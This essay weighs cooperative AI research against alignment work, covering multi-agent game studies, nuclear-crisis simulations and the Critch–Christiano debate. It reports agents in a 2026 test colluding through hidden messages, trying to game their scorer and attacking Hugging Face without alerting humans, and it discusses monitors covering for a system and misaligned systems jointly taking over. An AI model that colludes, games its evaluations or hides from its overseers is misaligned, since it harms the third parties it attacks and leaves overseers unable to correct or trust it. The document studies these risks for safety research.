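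The Concordia contest applied this approach to language models. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) tested the contestants' agents in unfamiliar situations that played out in ordinary language. The agents fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. The contest took place in 2024, so it too tested older models.

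More recently, *Cooperation Without Adaptation* tested groups of six agents, including groups that mixed different models. Groups made up only of GPT-5.6 Luna reached their target about 78% of the time. The success rate fell to 30% when one Qwen3-235B agent replaced a Luna agent. Every group of five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and one Qwen agent succeeded. One Grok 4.20 agent among five Qwen agents was enough for 83% of groups to succeed.

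One explanation is that some models give exactly their share, so the group fails if anyone gives less, while others give enough to cover a shortfall. Whatever the reason, a model's results with copies of itself poorly predicted its results in groups that included other models.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts when put in charge of fictional countries. The models tested are now well out of date.

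In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models, all from 2025. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in crises over alliances, resources and regime survival. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

Every turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move knew it was an accident.

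| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic strikes | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers only three cases. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

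No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced their level of violence. Nuclear threats also worked poorly, as the other side de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

Some of this behavior probably comes from the models following their instructions. They were playing national leaders in a contest that one side could win, and one of the leaders had an unpredictable, risk-tolerant style. Some scenarios included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

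Deadlines also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight that had one. Its median peak on Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne acknowledged that he couldn't fully separate the effect of each deadline from that of the scenario it belonged to.

The study can't show whether capability makes models more or less warlike, since it compares only three models, each from a different company. It also had no human players, but Payne mentions a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. Those models were very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

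*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch, but all nine models took part when the decision was presented as a move in a board game. Such refusals wouldn't protect anyone if a military planner could avoid them by describing the problem as an exercise.

### Does a low-stakes game predict behaviour in a crisis?

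Researchers could learn how models behave in nuclear crises from games played for points if models behaved the same way at every level of stakes, and some evidence suggests that broad tendencies do carry over. In an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Payne and a colleague found that OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, even when this was disastrous for them, and that Google's Gemini was ruthless. Payne saw striking parallels in the nuclear games, where GPT-5.2 was passive and other models took advantage of it. But GPT-5.2 stopped being passive when it faced a deadline.

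Claude Sonnet 4's announcements are a more worrying example. Its actions matched what it had announced 84% of the time when it chose low-level actions, but only 40% of the time when it chose the most aggressive ones. In the other 60% of those aggressive cases, it went further than it had announced. An observer who had watched only the early, mild exchanges would have trusted its word far too much. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the model decided when to escalate and often did so when it was losing.

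Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a simple way to vary the stakes, and it leaves defection the best response in a prisoner's dilemma. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that multiplying by 3 or by 10 did not qualitatively change the models' decisions. In contrast, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation changed by up to 64 percentage points, and that five models moved in different and often opposite directions.

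These results may be compatible, because the first study made the payoffs larger, while the second found much of the change when it made them smaller or left them as they were. Neither is strong evidence about how models behave when stakes are high. The models gain and lose nothing in these games, and reacting to smaller payoff numbers doesn't show that they would be cautious about a war. When experimenters raise real stakes for people, their behavior changes fairly modestly, and usually in the same direction for a given game.

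Changing the story has a much larger effect. For *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the risks involving several parties from a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks and used GPT-5.1 to turn them into 1,535 dilemmas. Each dilemma has the structure of a standard game, such as the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival country makes the same choice. They asked 15 models, none from 2026, to choose for each side separately.

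The two choices produced the best total outcome in 61% of cases. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated on both sides 98% of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast did so 2% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, did so 77% of the time, compared with 9% for the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro. Across all the models, greater capability didn't consistently lead to better outcomes.

Cobben and colleagues then removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and showed the models only the payoffs. On average, both sides defected 91% of the time, compared with 32% when the models read the stories. A test using only the payoffs would have made most of these models look almost incapable of cooperation, even though many cooperated in grave situations with the same structure.

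This is the best available evidence that results from abstract games don't carry over to high-stakes settings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the stakes, because the abstract game also lacks a story. A dilemma about two neighbours sharing a driveway might have produced just as much cooperation as one about autonomous weapons, which would mean that adding a story, rather than raising the stakes, made the difference.

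The severity ratings in the dataset can't settle this either. GPT-5.1 rated each scenario from 1 (minor) to 10 (catastrophic) while writing it, and nobody checked the ratings independently. No scenario scored below 3, and only 6.3% scored 9 or 10. The models also advised on a single decision rather than acting for a government through weeks of negotiation.

A remedy that works in most games could fail in the most dangerous ones. Cobben and colleagues told six models that the other side had promised to cooperate, or had signed a binding contract to do so. Both messages improved results on average. In the game of chicken, however, some models stood firm because they expected the other side to yield. Mutual crashes rose from 6% to 26% with promises and to 38% with contracts.

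### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same models the same payoffs in two stories, one with everyday stakes and one with grave stakes. For example, two delivery firms might share a loading bay, and two countries might share a limit on missiles. Researchers would match the stories for length, tone and the model's role, so that the stakes were the main difference. They would also need several stories of each kind, because a single pair might differ in other ways by accident.

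*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) already includes a sentence that frames a threat as existential. Researchers could add or remove such a sentence without changing the rest of a scenario.

The experiment should also go beyond the prisoner's dilemma to include chicken and bargaining games, repeated rounds, deadlines and partners running on other models, all of which have changed results in the studies above. The models should act for their side, with their choices affecting later rounds, rather than give advice once.

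Researchers would learn most by testing whether an improvement in the everyday stories carries over to the grave ones. Suppose new training raises the rate of good outcomes in the everyday stories from 50% to 80%. If it also raises the rate in the grave stories from 50% to 75%, most of the benefit has transferred. If the rate in the grave stories stays at 50%, the training has improved only everyday dealings. This test would work even if the models started at very different levels in the two settings.

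A model might still treat the grave scenarios as fiction. Cobben and colleagues had another model check 2,666 samples of reasoning for signs that the models had identified the scenario as a test and changed their behaviour because of it. It flagged only 0.34%. But a model can treat a scenario as fiction even when its reasoning contains no sign of this.

Experimenters could make the stakes more realistic by letting agents trade with real money, starting with a few dollars and moving up to thousands. If behaviour changed steadily as the sums grew, they could extrapolate the trend, but extending it from a lost budget to a nuclear war would still be mostly guesswork.

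## Could better cooperation between AI systems increase the risk?

AI systems that become much better at working together could also become better at working against the people who are meant to control them. Cooperation benefits the parties to it, and those parties may not include people. Most of the tests in the previous section still count more cooperation as the better result.

The conditions for useful research on AGI conflict, described earlier, don't account for the risk that more cooperative systems might collude at people's expense. The researchers who proposed the conditions acknowledged this risk and said that an overall assessment should include it.

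Research that helps AI systems cooperate could make conflict between them less likely and still increase the total risk, because it could also make collusion more likely. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 2% through conflict and 1% through collusion, and that the two never happen together. If the research halves the first figure but raises the second to 2.5%, the total rises from 3% to 3.5%.

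### Agreements at other people's expense

Suppose two shops sell the same product to 100 customers, each of whom will pay up to $10 for one unit. A unit costs the shops $6, and each shop has an AI system that sets its price in whole dollars. Customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge $10, each makes $200. A shop that cuts its price to $9 sells to everyone and makes $300, so its rival has a reason to go lower. This continues until both charge $7 and each makes $50.

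For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and repetition can solve it as it did for the two countries with a weapons limit. Suppose each system charges $10 until the other undercuts it, then charges $7 forever. Neither gains by undercutting if the chance of another round is at least 40%. Each shop makes $150 more per round than it would by competing, and the customers together pay $300 more.

A researcher who scored the two systems only on their own payoffs would count the outcome as a success. Dafoe and colleagues cited work in economics and law arguing that pricing algorithms may make such collusion more likely, even if the firms never communicate. They also gave more familiar examples, such as students who share answers in an exam and criminals who use online reputation systems to deal with one another.

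Collusion between AI systems can raise prices, but it becomes an existential risk if people depend on some of those systems to keep others under control. Suppose three monitoring systems check a powerful system's work, and each independently catches 80% of its attempts at sabotage. All three would miss only 0.8% of attempts. But if the monitors cover for the system, they report nothing, however good they are at detecting sabotage. Training them to cooperate with other AI systems could therefore ruin a safeguard that would otherwise have worked.

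### Skills that serve threats as well as promises

All four capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues wanted to improve have coercive uses. A negotiator who understands what the other side fears can avoid provoking them or threaten them more effectively. To communicate when interests conflict, a system has to learn to send messages that others believe and to recognise lies, and both abilities are useful to a liar. Commitment makes both promises and threats credible. Someone who can design institutions can also design them to enforce obedience.

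It may be hard to teach AI systems to cooperate without also teaching them to coerce or fight. As Dafoe and colleagues pointed out, a contract works partly because a court can punish whoever breaks it, and competition between groups has been one of the main causes of cooperation within them. Training that pits teams of agents against each other might be a good way to teach teamwork, but it would also teach the teams to fight.

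They nevertheless gave several reasons for Dafoe's view that society benefits from gains in cooperative skill, at least when those gains are large and widely shared. Cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect, so if nearly everyone takes part, the benefits should usually outweigh the harm. They also argued that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither wins more often than before, whereas two people who learn to cooperate are both better off.

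The chess comparison holds only if both players take lessons. Two countries with equally good negotiating systems might well cancel out each other's threats. But if AI systems improve at bargaining, persuasion and planning while people stay as they are, nothing cancels out the systems' advantage over people. Nuclear deterrence, which Dafoe and colleagues cited as a case where even destructive abilities had balanced, also gives little protection against faults that make both sides stand firm by mistake.

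Their remaining argument was that cells combined into organisms and tribes into states, and that these larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller, less cooperative ones. This is some evidence that cooperation wins in the long run, but not that everyone absorbed into the larger structure does well. Many states, for example, grew by conquest. If people became the weaker party inside a larger system run by AI, the system could succeed while they did badly.

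### Larger fleets and fewer people

Better cooperation could also increase the risk without any AI system trying to harm anyone. A company whose delivery robots keep blocking each other has to employ people to sort out the jams, which limits how many robots it can run. Once the robots can clear jams themselves, the company can run more of them with fewer supervisors. Critch worried that fleets like these would gradually displace people by cooperating better and faster than people do.

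Critch's post also illustrates the problem of scale with a calculation. To be just 55% sure that a million operations will all avoid some disaster, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each operation. Suppose research on cooperation halves each operation's chance of causing the disaster, but the company responds by running ten times as many operations. If failures are independent, the chance that all of them avoid the disaster falls from 55% to about 5%.

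That result depends on what was limiting the company before. If its robots were already reliable enough to sell, and hardware prices kept the fleet small, then making each operation safer is simply a benefit. The danger is greatest when poor coordination is the main thing stopping companies from replacing people, which is also when they have the most reason to pay for the research themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

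In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents cooperated on a real attack. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way, which left many agents with an impossible task. OpenAI meant all the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another.

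Two researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its private data.

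The agents mostly wanted to learn how OpenAI would score their test so that they could cheat. They had already worked out the answers, but they believed a checker would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such checker. The agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the answers they had, but they passed the mistaken belief in a checker on to each other and acted on it.

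The agents organised themselves quickly. One assigned work to hundreds of others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents invented personal mailboxes, a way to veto each other's plans and, after one accidentally impersonated another, a system of cryptographic signatures. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might give the rest useful information. When one hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds" of other agents.

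Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the plan. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents alerted one.

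### How spontaneous was the cooperation?

No one had asked these agents to form a group, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The incident is therefore good evidence that designing a test to isolate agents does not guarantee that they will stay isolated, and that agents can build a working organisation within days without people setting one up.

The attack is weaker evidence that AI systems will cooperate without any training to do so. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the group's agreement with OpenAI did not cover investigating whether this explained the behaviour. About 95% of the agents were also copies of a single internal model. Copies of one model working on similar tasks can often guess what a terse message means, and the agents did seem to understand messages that gave very little context.

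The agents also had little to disagree about. They were all looking for a way to trick the scorer, and one agent's success would not have reduced another's, so the coordination they needed didn't involve dividing anything. The incident is therefore very weak evidence of how two rival governments' systems would bargain over a river or an island.

The sacrifices look less surprising for a similar reason. Many of the volunteers believed they had spoiled their own chances by seeing the answer too early. One that still had a very large budget left decided that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so giving up was rational. However, the investigators noticed no agents trying to free-ride. Several of the reasoning models in the public-goods experiment did free-ride, so a developer who had relied on those games would have been unprepared for how the agents behaved in July.

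The incident also doesn't show how far the agents would have gone. They were trying to pass a test, and under their terms the investigators did not consider whether such agents would do much worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as operating "under reduced safeguards" and attributes the incident mainly to the internal model, which the company had not released. But it also calls the models' actions misaligned with their assigned tasks. Agents that had stuck to those tasks would have had no reason to attack anyone, so the incident was an alignment failure that cooperation made much larger.

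Research that made AI agents better at cooperating might have made the attack on Hugging Face worse. The agents often hindered each other. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead with it, and others complained that someone had overwritten their work. The group never found the general method of cheating it was looking for, but it could have got further if the agents had cooperated more skilfully.

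### Would these skills arrive anyway?

People who work on cooperative AI generally accept that the skills they study are dangerous. They usually reply that AI developers are already improving those skills for other reasons, so the field should help the beneficial uses develop ahead of the harmful ones.

The events of July give some support to the first half of this reply. The agents invented mailboxes and signatures in less than a week, so they had little to learn from a published paper on how agents might communicate, and withholding such a paper would have protected nobody.

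But the same reasoning reduces the credit for good results, since *R*₀, the risk without the research, would already reflect them too. Researchers can't use it to play down their part in helping a cartel without also playing down their part in preventing a war.

The reply works best for tools that neither companies nor the agents themselves have much reason to build. A company gains from agents that complete deals, but much less from a tool that lets outsiders check whether those deals harm them. Agents that cheat are not going to build a tool that exposes cheating. Research on such tools could change the order in which abilities arrive. For example, a method of detecting collusion might be ready a year before companies hand over critical work to large groups of agents, rather than a year after.

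Detection is hard even when the evidence is plentiful. The agents in July wrote their plans in messages and private reasoning, but there was far too much text for three people to read. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, to read it, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. One of the model's summaries didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to protect other agents, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

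OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not test this, but they thought the cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Because such safeguards look for hacking, they would be less useful against agents that collude through harmless-looking steps, as when three monitors each report that they have found nothing.

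### Would peaceful misaligned systems be better?

Another defence of the research is that it could help if alignment fails. People might then prefer misaligned systems that settle disputes to ones that fight. There may be a period when such systems have escaped control but people can still resist, and a deal then could leave both sides better off than a war.

Whether an AI system accepts a deal could depend on how much it values additional resources. Suppose a system can get 30% of some resource by agreement, or fight for a 50% chance of getting all of it. If it values every unit equally, fighting is worth 0.5 to it and the deal only 0.3, so it fights. If the value it places on a share is the square root of that share, the deal is worth about 0.55 and fighting is still worth 0.5, so it accepts. A developer who couldn't make a system obedient might still manage to make it value each additional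 unit less than the last.

A peaceful disposition towards other AI systems is less clearly beneficial. Suppose three misaligned systems each control a third of a country's data centres. If they distrust each other, people might persuade one to expose the other two, but if they can make a binding agreement, they can take over together and divide the gains without fighting. For someone worried mainly about s-risks, the agreement may still be better, because it avoids a war in which each side threatens what the others care about. Someone worried only about human extinction could reasonably prefer the distrust, provided that a war between the systems wouldn't kill everyone too.

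*AI Co-operation and AI Alignment*, a forum post written after the attack, raises the more hopeful possibility that systems that cooperate spontaneously with each other could also come to cooperate with people, and that this might be easier than giving them human goals. The July agents' behavior is not encouraging. They took risks for agents they had only just met, but rarely let the interests of Hugging Face or its users stop them. Whatever made them help their "peers" did not extend much to the people they attacked, and a project that only strengthened it would not have helped those people.

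### Telling helpful projects from harmful ones

Dafoe and colleagues asked whether some skills might be more useful for cooperation than for coercion. They suggested that non-binding talk could be one, since a listener who gains nothing from it can ignore it. Contracts that bind several parties could be another, unlike the one-sided commitments that make threats credible. They also mentioned trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what a party has observed.

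These distinctions protect the parties to an agreement from one another, but they do much less for outsiders, because a skill that is useless for extortion can still be very useful for collusion. The agents in July were free to ignore the message board, and most of those that found it joined willingly. The shops in the pricing example could sign a contract that binds both equally, and their customers would be no better off.

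Researchers may find it easier to separate helpful from harmful cooperation by the situations in which agents use a skill. They could test each new training method in two kinds of task, one where cooperation benefits everyone affected and one where it harms an outsider. If the method raises cooperation from 40% to 70% in the first kind and leaves it at 20% in the second, the agents have learned to take outsiders into account. If cooperation also rises to 50% in the second kind, they have only learned to work together. The tests should include agents from different developers and cases where the outsider is a human supervisor.

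A good result would not be conclusive, since agents might behave well only when they suspect a test. It would still be more informative than the results of most current experiments, which measure only the players' payoffs.

Funders also have to consider who would use the results. A method that mainly lets companies run larger fleets with fewer people deserves more suspicion than one that lets people inspect or stop what a fleet is doing. Funders should also consider whether both sides of a dispute could adopt the method, because the argument that coercive gains cancel out fails if only one side has them. The table applies these considerations to four kinds of project.

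| Project | Intended benefit | How it could backfire | What a funder could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training agents to reach agreements with strangers | Fewer conflicts between rival systems | Cartels, or monitors that cover for the systems they check | Tests where cooperation harms an outsider |
| Signed messages between agents | Less impersonation and fewer broken deals | Better organised attacks | Signing keys that people issue and can revoke |
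| Detecting collusion | Earlier warning of joint misbehaviour | Agents learn to hide from the detector | A detector that developers never use as a training signal |
| Avoiding spite in training | Fewer agents that harm others for its own sake | Misaligned systems find it easier to join forces | Tests of how agents treat people as well as each other |

The first project carries the most risk because it teaches a skill that a group of misaligned agents would need, and nothing in the training limits that skill to good uses. Signatures are safer if people control the keys, although the July agents made their own. The work on detection and spite is more likely to reduce the risk overall, because a detector is of little use to colluding agents, and removing an agent's spite removes one motive for harming people even if the agent keeps all its skills.

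## How does the case for cooperative AI compare with the case for other alignment work?

Someone who wants to reduce existential risk can work on getting a single AI system to do what its developer wants, rather than on groups of systems. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop ways of training AI on people's preferences, defended that choice against Critch in comments on two of Critch's posts in 2020 and 2021. They disagreed at least as much about what AI companies would do anyway as about what could go wrong.

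### The direct case for alignment

Christiano's argument has few steps. It seems plausible that AI systems will try to do things that nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people. Research that gives developers better control over what their systems try to do lowers this risk, because it makes the systems more likely to try to do what the developers want.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to run a power grid and rewards it whenever the control room's screens show no faults. The system might learn to keep the screens clear rather than keep the power on. While it is weak, engineers notice the blackouts and retrain it, but a much more capable system might stop them. Nobody, including the company, wants this outcome. A training method that made the system aim at a working grid would remove the danger without requiring any agreement from rivals.

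Christiano asked Critch where this argument went wrong and suggested some possible answers. Developers might gain enough control without extra research, or refuse to deploy a system until they had it. Systems that try to do what their developers want might not be much better than systems that don't. Or other risks might be larger.

### What will companies pay for?

Critch thought companies would pay for much of the work on alignment. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said that getting AI to do what a person wants is "not going to be neglected, because it's so profitable". He counted Netflix's public contest to improve its film recommendations as an alignment problem.

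He expected people to keep neglecting hard, unprofitable problems, such as getting AI systems from different institutions to cooperate. A government could settle a dispute between Uber's and Waymo's self-driving cars by writing rules for both, but no regulator has authority over rival countries.

Critch compared how humanity might die to a mix-up over a medical bill. A patient sees a neurologist and later gets a huge bill because nobody obtained the insurer's approval. The patient, the doctor, the office staff and the insurer could each have prevented this, and none of them wanted it, but no one in particular is at fault. Critch thought AI companies would work hard on dangers for which the public clearly holds them responsible, and he was more worried about dangers for which no one is responsible.

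He also argued that powerful institutions would need to cooperate before they could align one extremely capable system and ask it how to organise society. He accepted that this plan could work in principle, but as the institutions came close to building such a system, he expected them to come into conflict over whose values it should have.

In his 2020 post, Critch went further and argued that progress on alignment is generally unhelpful to existential safety. He thought it would bring forward the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them. He rated ten research areas, each out of 10, and described the scores as entirely subjective. Six of the areas appear below. A higher neglect score means that an area gets less attention than it deserves.

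| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Critch told Christiano that he thought existential failure was more likely to come from other problems than from individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators. Yet he rated multi-agent reinforcement learning, cooperative AI's best-known experimental method, only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of machines. So someone can believe that the greatest danger lies in how AI systems interact and still think that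 most multi-agent research does little to reduce it.

The field's theoretical work scored only slightly better. Critch counted game theory and decision theory as part of agent foundations, and named Conitzer's research group as one of that area's main centres. He thought contributions aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful, but warned that a deep understanding of decisions could also help people build harmful systems. However, he gave the area his highest score for educational value.

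Interpretability, which is research on making the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people, belongs to both alignment research and cooperative AI, and it is one of the areas Critch scored highest. He classified it as work on one human and one AI system, but he valued it partly for its effect on relations between institutions. Institutions that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, which would make it hard for them to cooperate. For example, a government that could verify how its rival's missile-warning system works would have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

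### Making a law feasible before anyone proposes it

Critch gave high scores to areas that he expected to help society control AI. He used *governance demand* to mean social or political pressure for AI technology to produce or avoid some large-scale effect, such as pressure for it to be fair or not to cause human extinction. Lawmakers are reluctant to require things that look technically impossible, so researchers can make a future law more likely by showing early that companies could comply with it.

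Suppose that in 2031 a parliament considers requiring companies to check whether their trading agents collude with other companies' agents. If a reliable test is still ten years of research away, the companies can say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody could obey such a law. That claim is much harder to make if researchers have already published a test, and harder still once one company is using it. Critch thought that developing solutions like this before governments require them was the most important kind of work a computer scientist can do for existential safety, as long as researchers don't exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

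The argument supports some cooperative AI research more than the rest. A regulator could require a collusion test, or a record of which agent made which promise. But no parliament could impose its standard of fairness on a foreign rival's negotiating system, so bargaining research would need some other way to have an effect.

One commenter, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that a lack of technology was holding back oversight. Regulators already make such companies document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the process isn't good enough. Governments could apply the same rules to AI developers without any new research. Another commenter objected that many demands for accountability are unjust or useless, such as demands for rules that protect established firms from new competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should help only with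 legitimate demands.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, thought alignment research could also make future laws feasible. Many governance demands will be for AI systems to have some loosely described property, such as almost never deceiving people into thinking they are human. To meet that demand, developers must work out which behaviour counts as deception, train the system to avoid it, and make sure the training still works in unfamiliar situations, all of which are ordinary alignment problems. Critch's argument is a good reason to prefer research that future laws will depend on, but it doesn't favour cooperation over alignment in general.

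### Would better alignment have stopped the production web?

In 2021 Christiano and Critch argued about the production web, Critch's story of automated firms that gradually push people out. Christiano thought this story and the others in Critch's post would "basically be resolved" if aligning one system with one owner worked well. By the end of the story, the firms' nominal shareholders can't collect their profits because they accepted software that was more capable but less reliably aligned. Progress on alignment would make that tradeoff less tempting.

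Suppose safe software, which reliably serves a firm's owners, earns $100 million a year, while software whose aims nobody can check earns $130 million. A firm that chooses the safe software gives up $30 million a year and may lose its market to less careful rivals. If alignment research raises the safe software's earnings to $128 million, the firm gives up only $2 million a year.

Critch replied that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and that solving it requires being good at both cooperation and alignment. In the example, each firm still earns $2 million more with the unsafe software, so in a ruthless market the research might only delay the outcome. The firms could prevent it by agreeing to ban the unsafe software, or a government could impose a ban. But the firms would put up much less resistance to a ban that cost them $2 million than to one that cost them $30 million,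 so the alignment research would make cooperation easier.

Christiano then said that they seemed to broadly agree. He thought better coordination would make aligned AI more likely, as would wiser or smarter people, and that the question was how much each improvement achieves for the effort. He estimated that, as ways to get aligned AI, such general improvements usually achieve less per unit of effort than direct work on alignment, though they also help with many other problems. He ranked improving cooperation above giving people bigger brains, but below giving people and institutions more accurate beliefs. Critch largely agreed.

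Christiano and Critch still disagreed about which work on cooperation was worth doing. Christiano thought reasonably aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people, so he would rather improve existing institutions, or study their problems in detail, than work on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thought AI posed a distinctive coordination problem, and that Christiano might be underestimating how much technical work could help people cooperate. His example was blockchain technology, which lets people make agreements that software carries out automatically.

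Some differences are real. For example, a party could let a rival test a copy of its AI negotiator. Christiano's preference for institutions still makes sense for many disputes, because a better negotiating system is of little use to two governments that refuse to talk.

Christiano is probably right about the production web, where the owners lose control of their own firms. His claim applies less easily to the river dispute described earlier, in which both AI systems faithfully serve their countries and neither country gets a dam. Better alignment could help there only if it led the systems to consult their owners in time and the owners were willing to compromise.

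### Does reliability research make AI safer, or only earlier?

Much of Critch's case against alignment work depends on how companies decide when to release a product. He assumed they release it once it reaches a certain level of reliability. Under that assumption, better research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable product. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so progress on reliability gives customers a somewhat slower but more reliable product.

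Suppose a system's reliability and speed both start at 50 points and rise by 10 points a year, and that extra research would make reliability rise by 20 points a year instead. The table compares two release rules.

| Release rule | Without the extra research | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability reaches 90 (Critch's assumption) | Year 4, reliability 90 | Year 2, reliability 90 |
| Reliability plus speed reaches 160 (Christiano's) | Year 3, reliability 80, speed 80 | Year 2, reliability 90, speed 70 |

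Under Critch's rule, the research gives society two fewer years to prepare and brings no benefit. Under Christiano's rule, it makes the product more reliable, but the product still arrives a year early. Even someone who accepts Christiano's rule has to decide whether ten points of reliability are worth losing a year of preparation.

Christiano also pointed out that the production-web story seemed to contradict Critch's assumption, because the firms in it accept less reliable alignment in return for more capability. Critch clarified that he expected companies to make their systems reliable enough to give their owners a competitive advantage, but not reliable enough for the global economy to keep people alive. They ended the discussion there, partly because much of the relevant information about companies' plans was confidential.

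Critch's argument is strongest against research that fixes faults customers notice. A chatbot that misunderstands every third request won't sell, so preference learning probably brings its release forward. Customers are much less likely to notice that a system would deceive its developers once in a million tasks. If companies would have released the system anyway, research that removes this fault makes it safer without bringing its release forward.

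More recently, Nielsen (2025) makes a similar complaint in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. He thinks the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies, rather than loss of control. If he is right, even a perfectly aligned system could be disastrous in the wrong hands. The same complaint applies to cooperative AI, because it could enable the larger fleets that Critch feared.

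### Which is more likely to fall behind?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, drew a distinction that helps explain why Critch and Christiano reached different conclusions. She called the alignment of one AI system with one user *atomic* alignment, and the alignment of all AI systems together with society *social* alignment. The outcome depends on whether each kind of alignment keeps up as AI becomes more capable.

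If atomic alignment falls behind, powerful AI serves nobody, and the future contains almost nothing that people value. If atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment doesn't, AI serves a small part of the population, which may gain absolute power and abuse it, and factions may also go to war. If both keep up, AI benefits everyone. Kosoy thought rule by a minority was arguably better than a future without value, though she could imagine cases in which it was worse. For someone with the s-risk motive, one such case might be a war in which each faction's AI threatens whatever the others care about.

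Suppose the good outcome requires both kinds of alignment. Let *a* be the probability that atomic alignment succeeds, and *s* the probability that social alignment succeeds if atomic alignment does. The probability of the good outcome is then *a* × *s*. If *a* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.8, this probability is 24%. Raising *a* by 0.1 increases it to 32%, while raising *s* by 0.1 increases it only to 27%. If instead *a* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.5, the probability is 45%. Raising *a* by 0.1 then increases it to 50%, while raising *s* by 0.1 increases it to 54%.

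In this model, research does the most good on whichever kind of alignment is more likely to fail. Someone who expects companies to solve atomic alignment for profit should work on social alignment, and someone who expects them to fail should work on atomic alignment. The model assumes that progress on both is equally hard, which is doubtful, and it treats every outcome except the best as equally bad.

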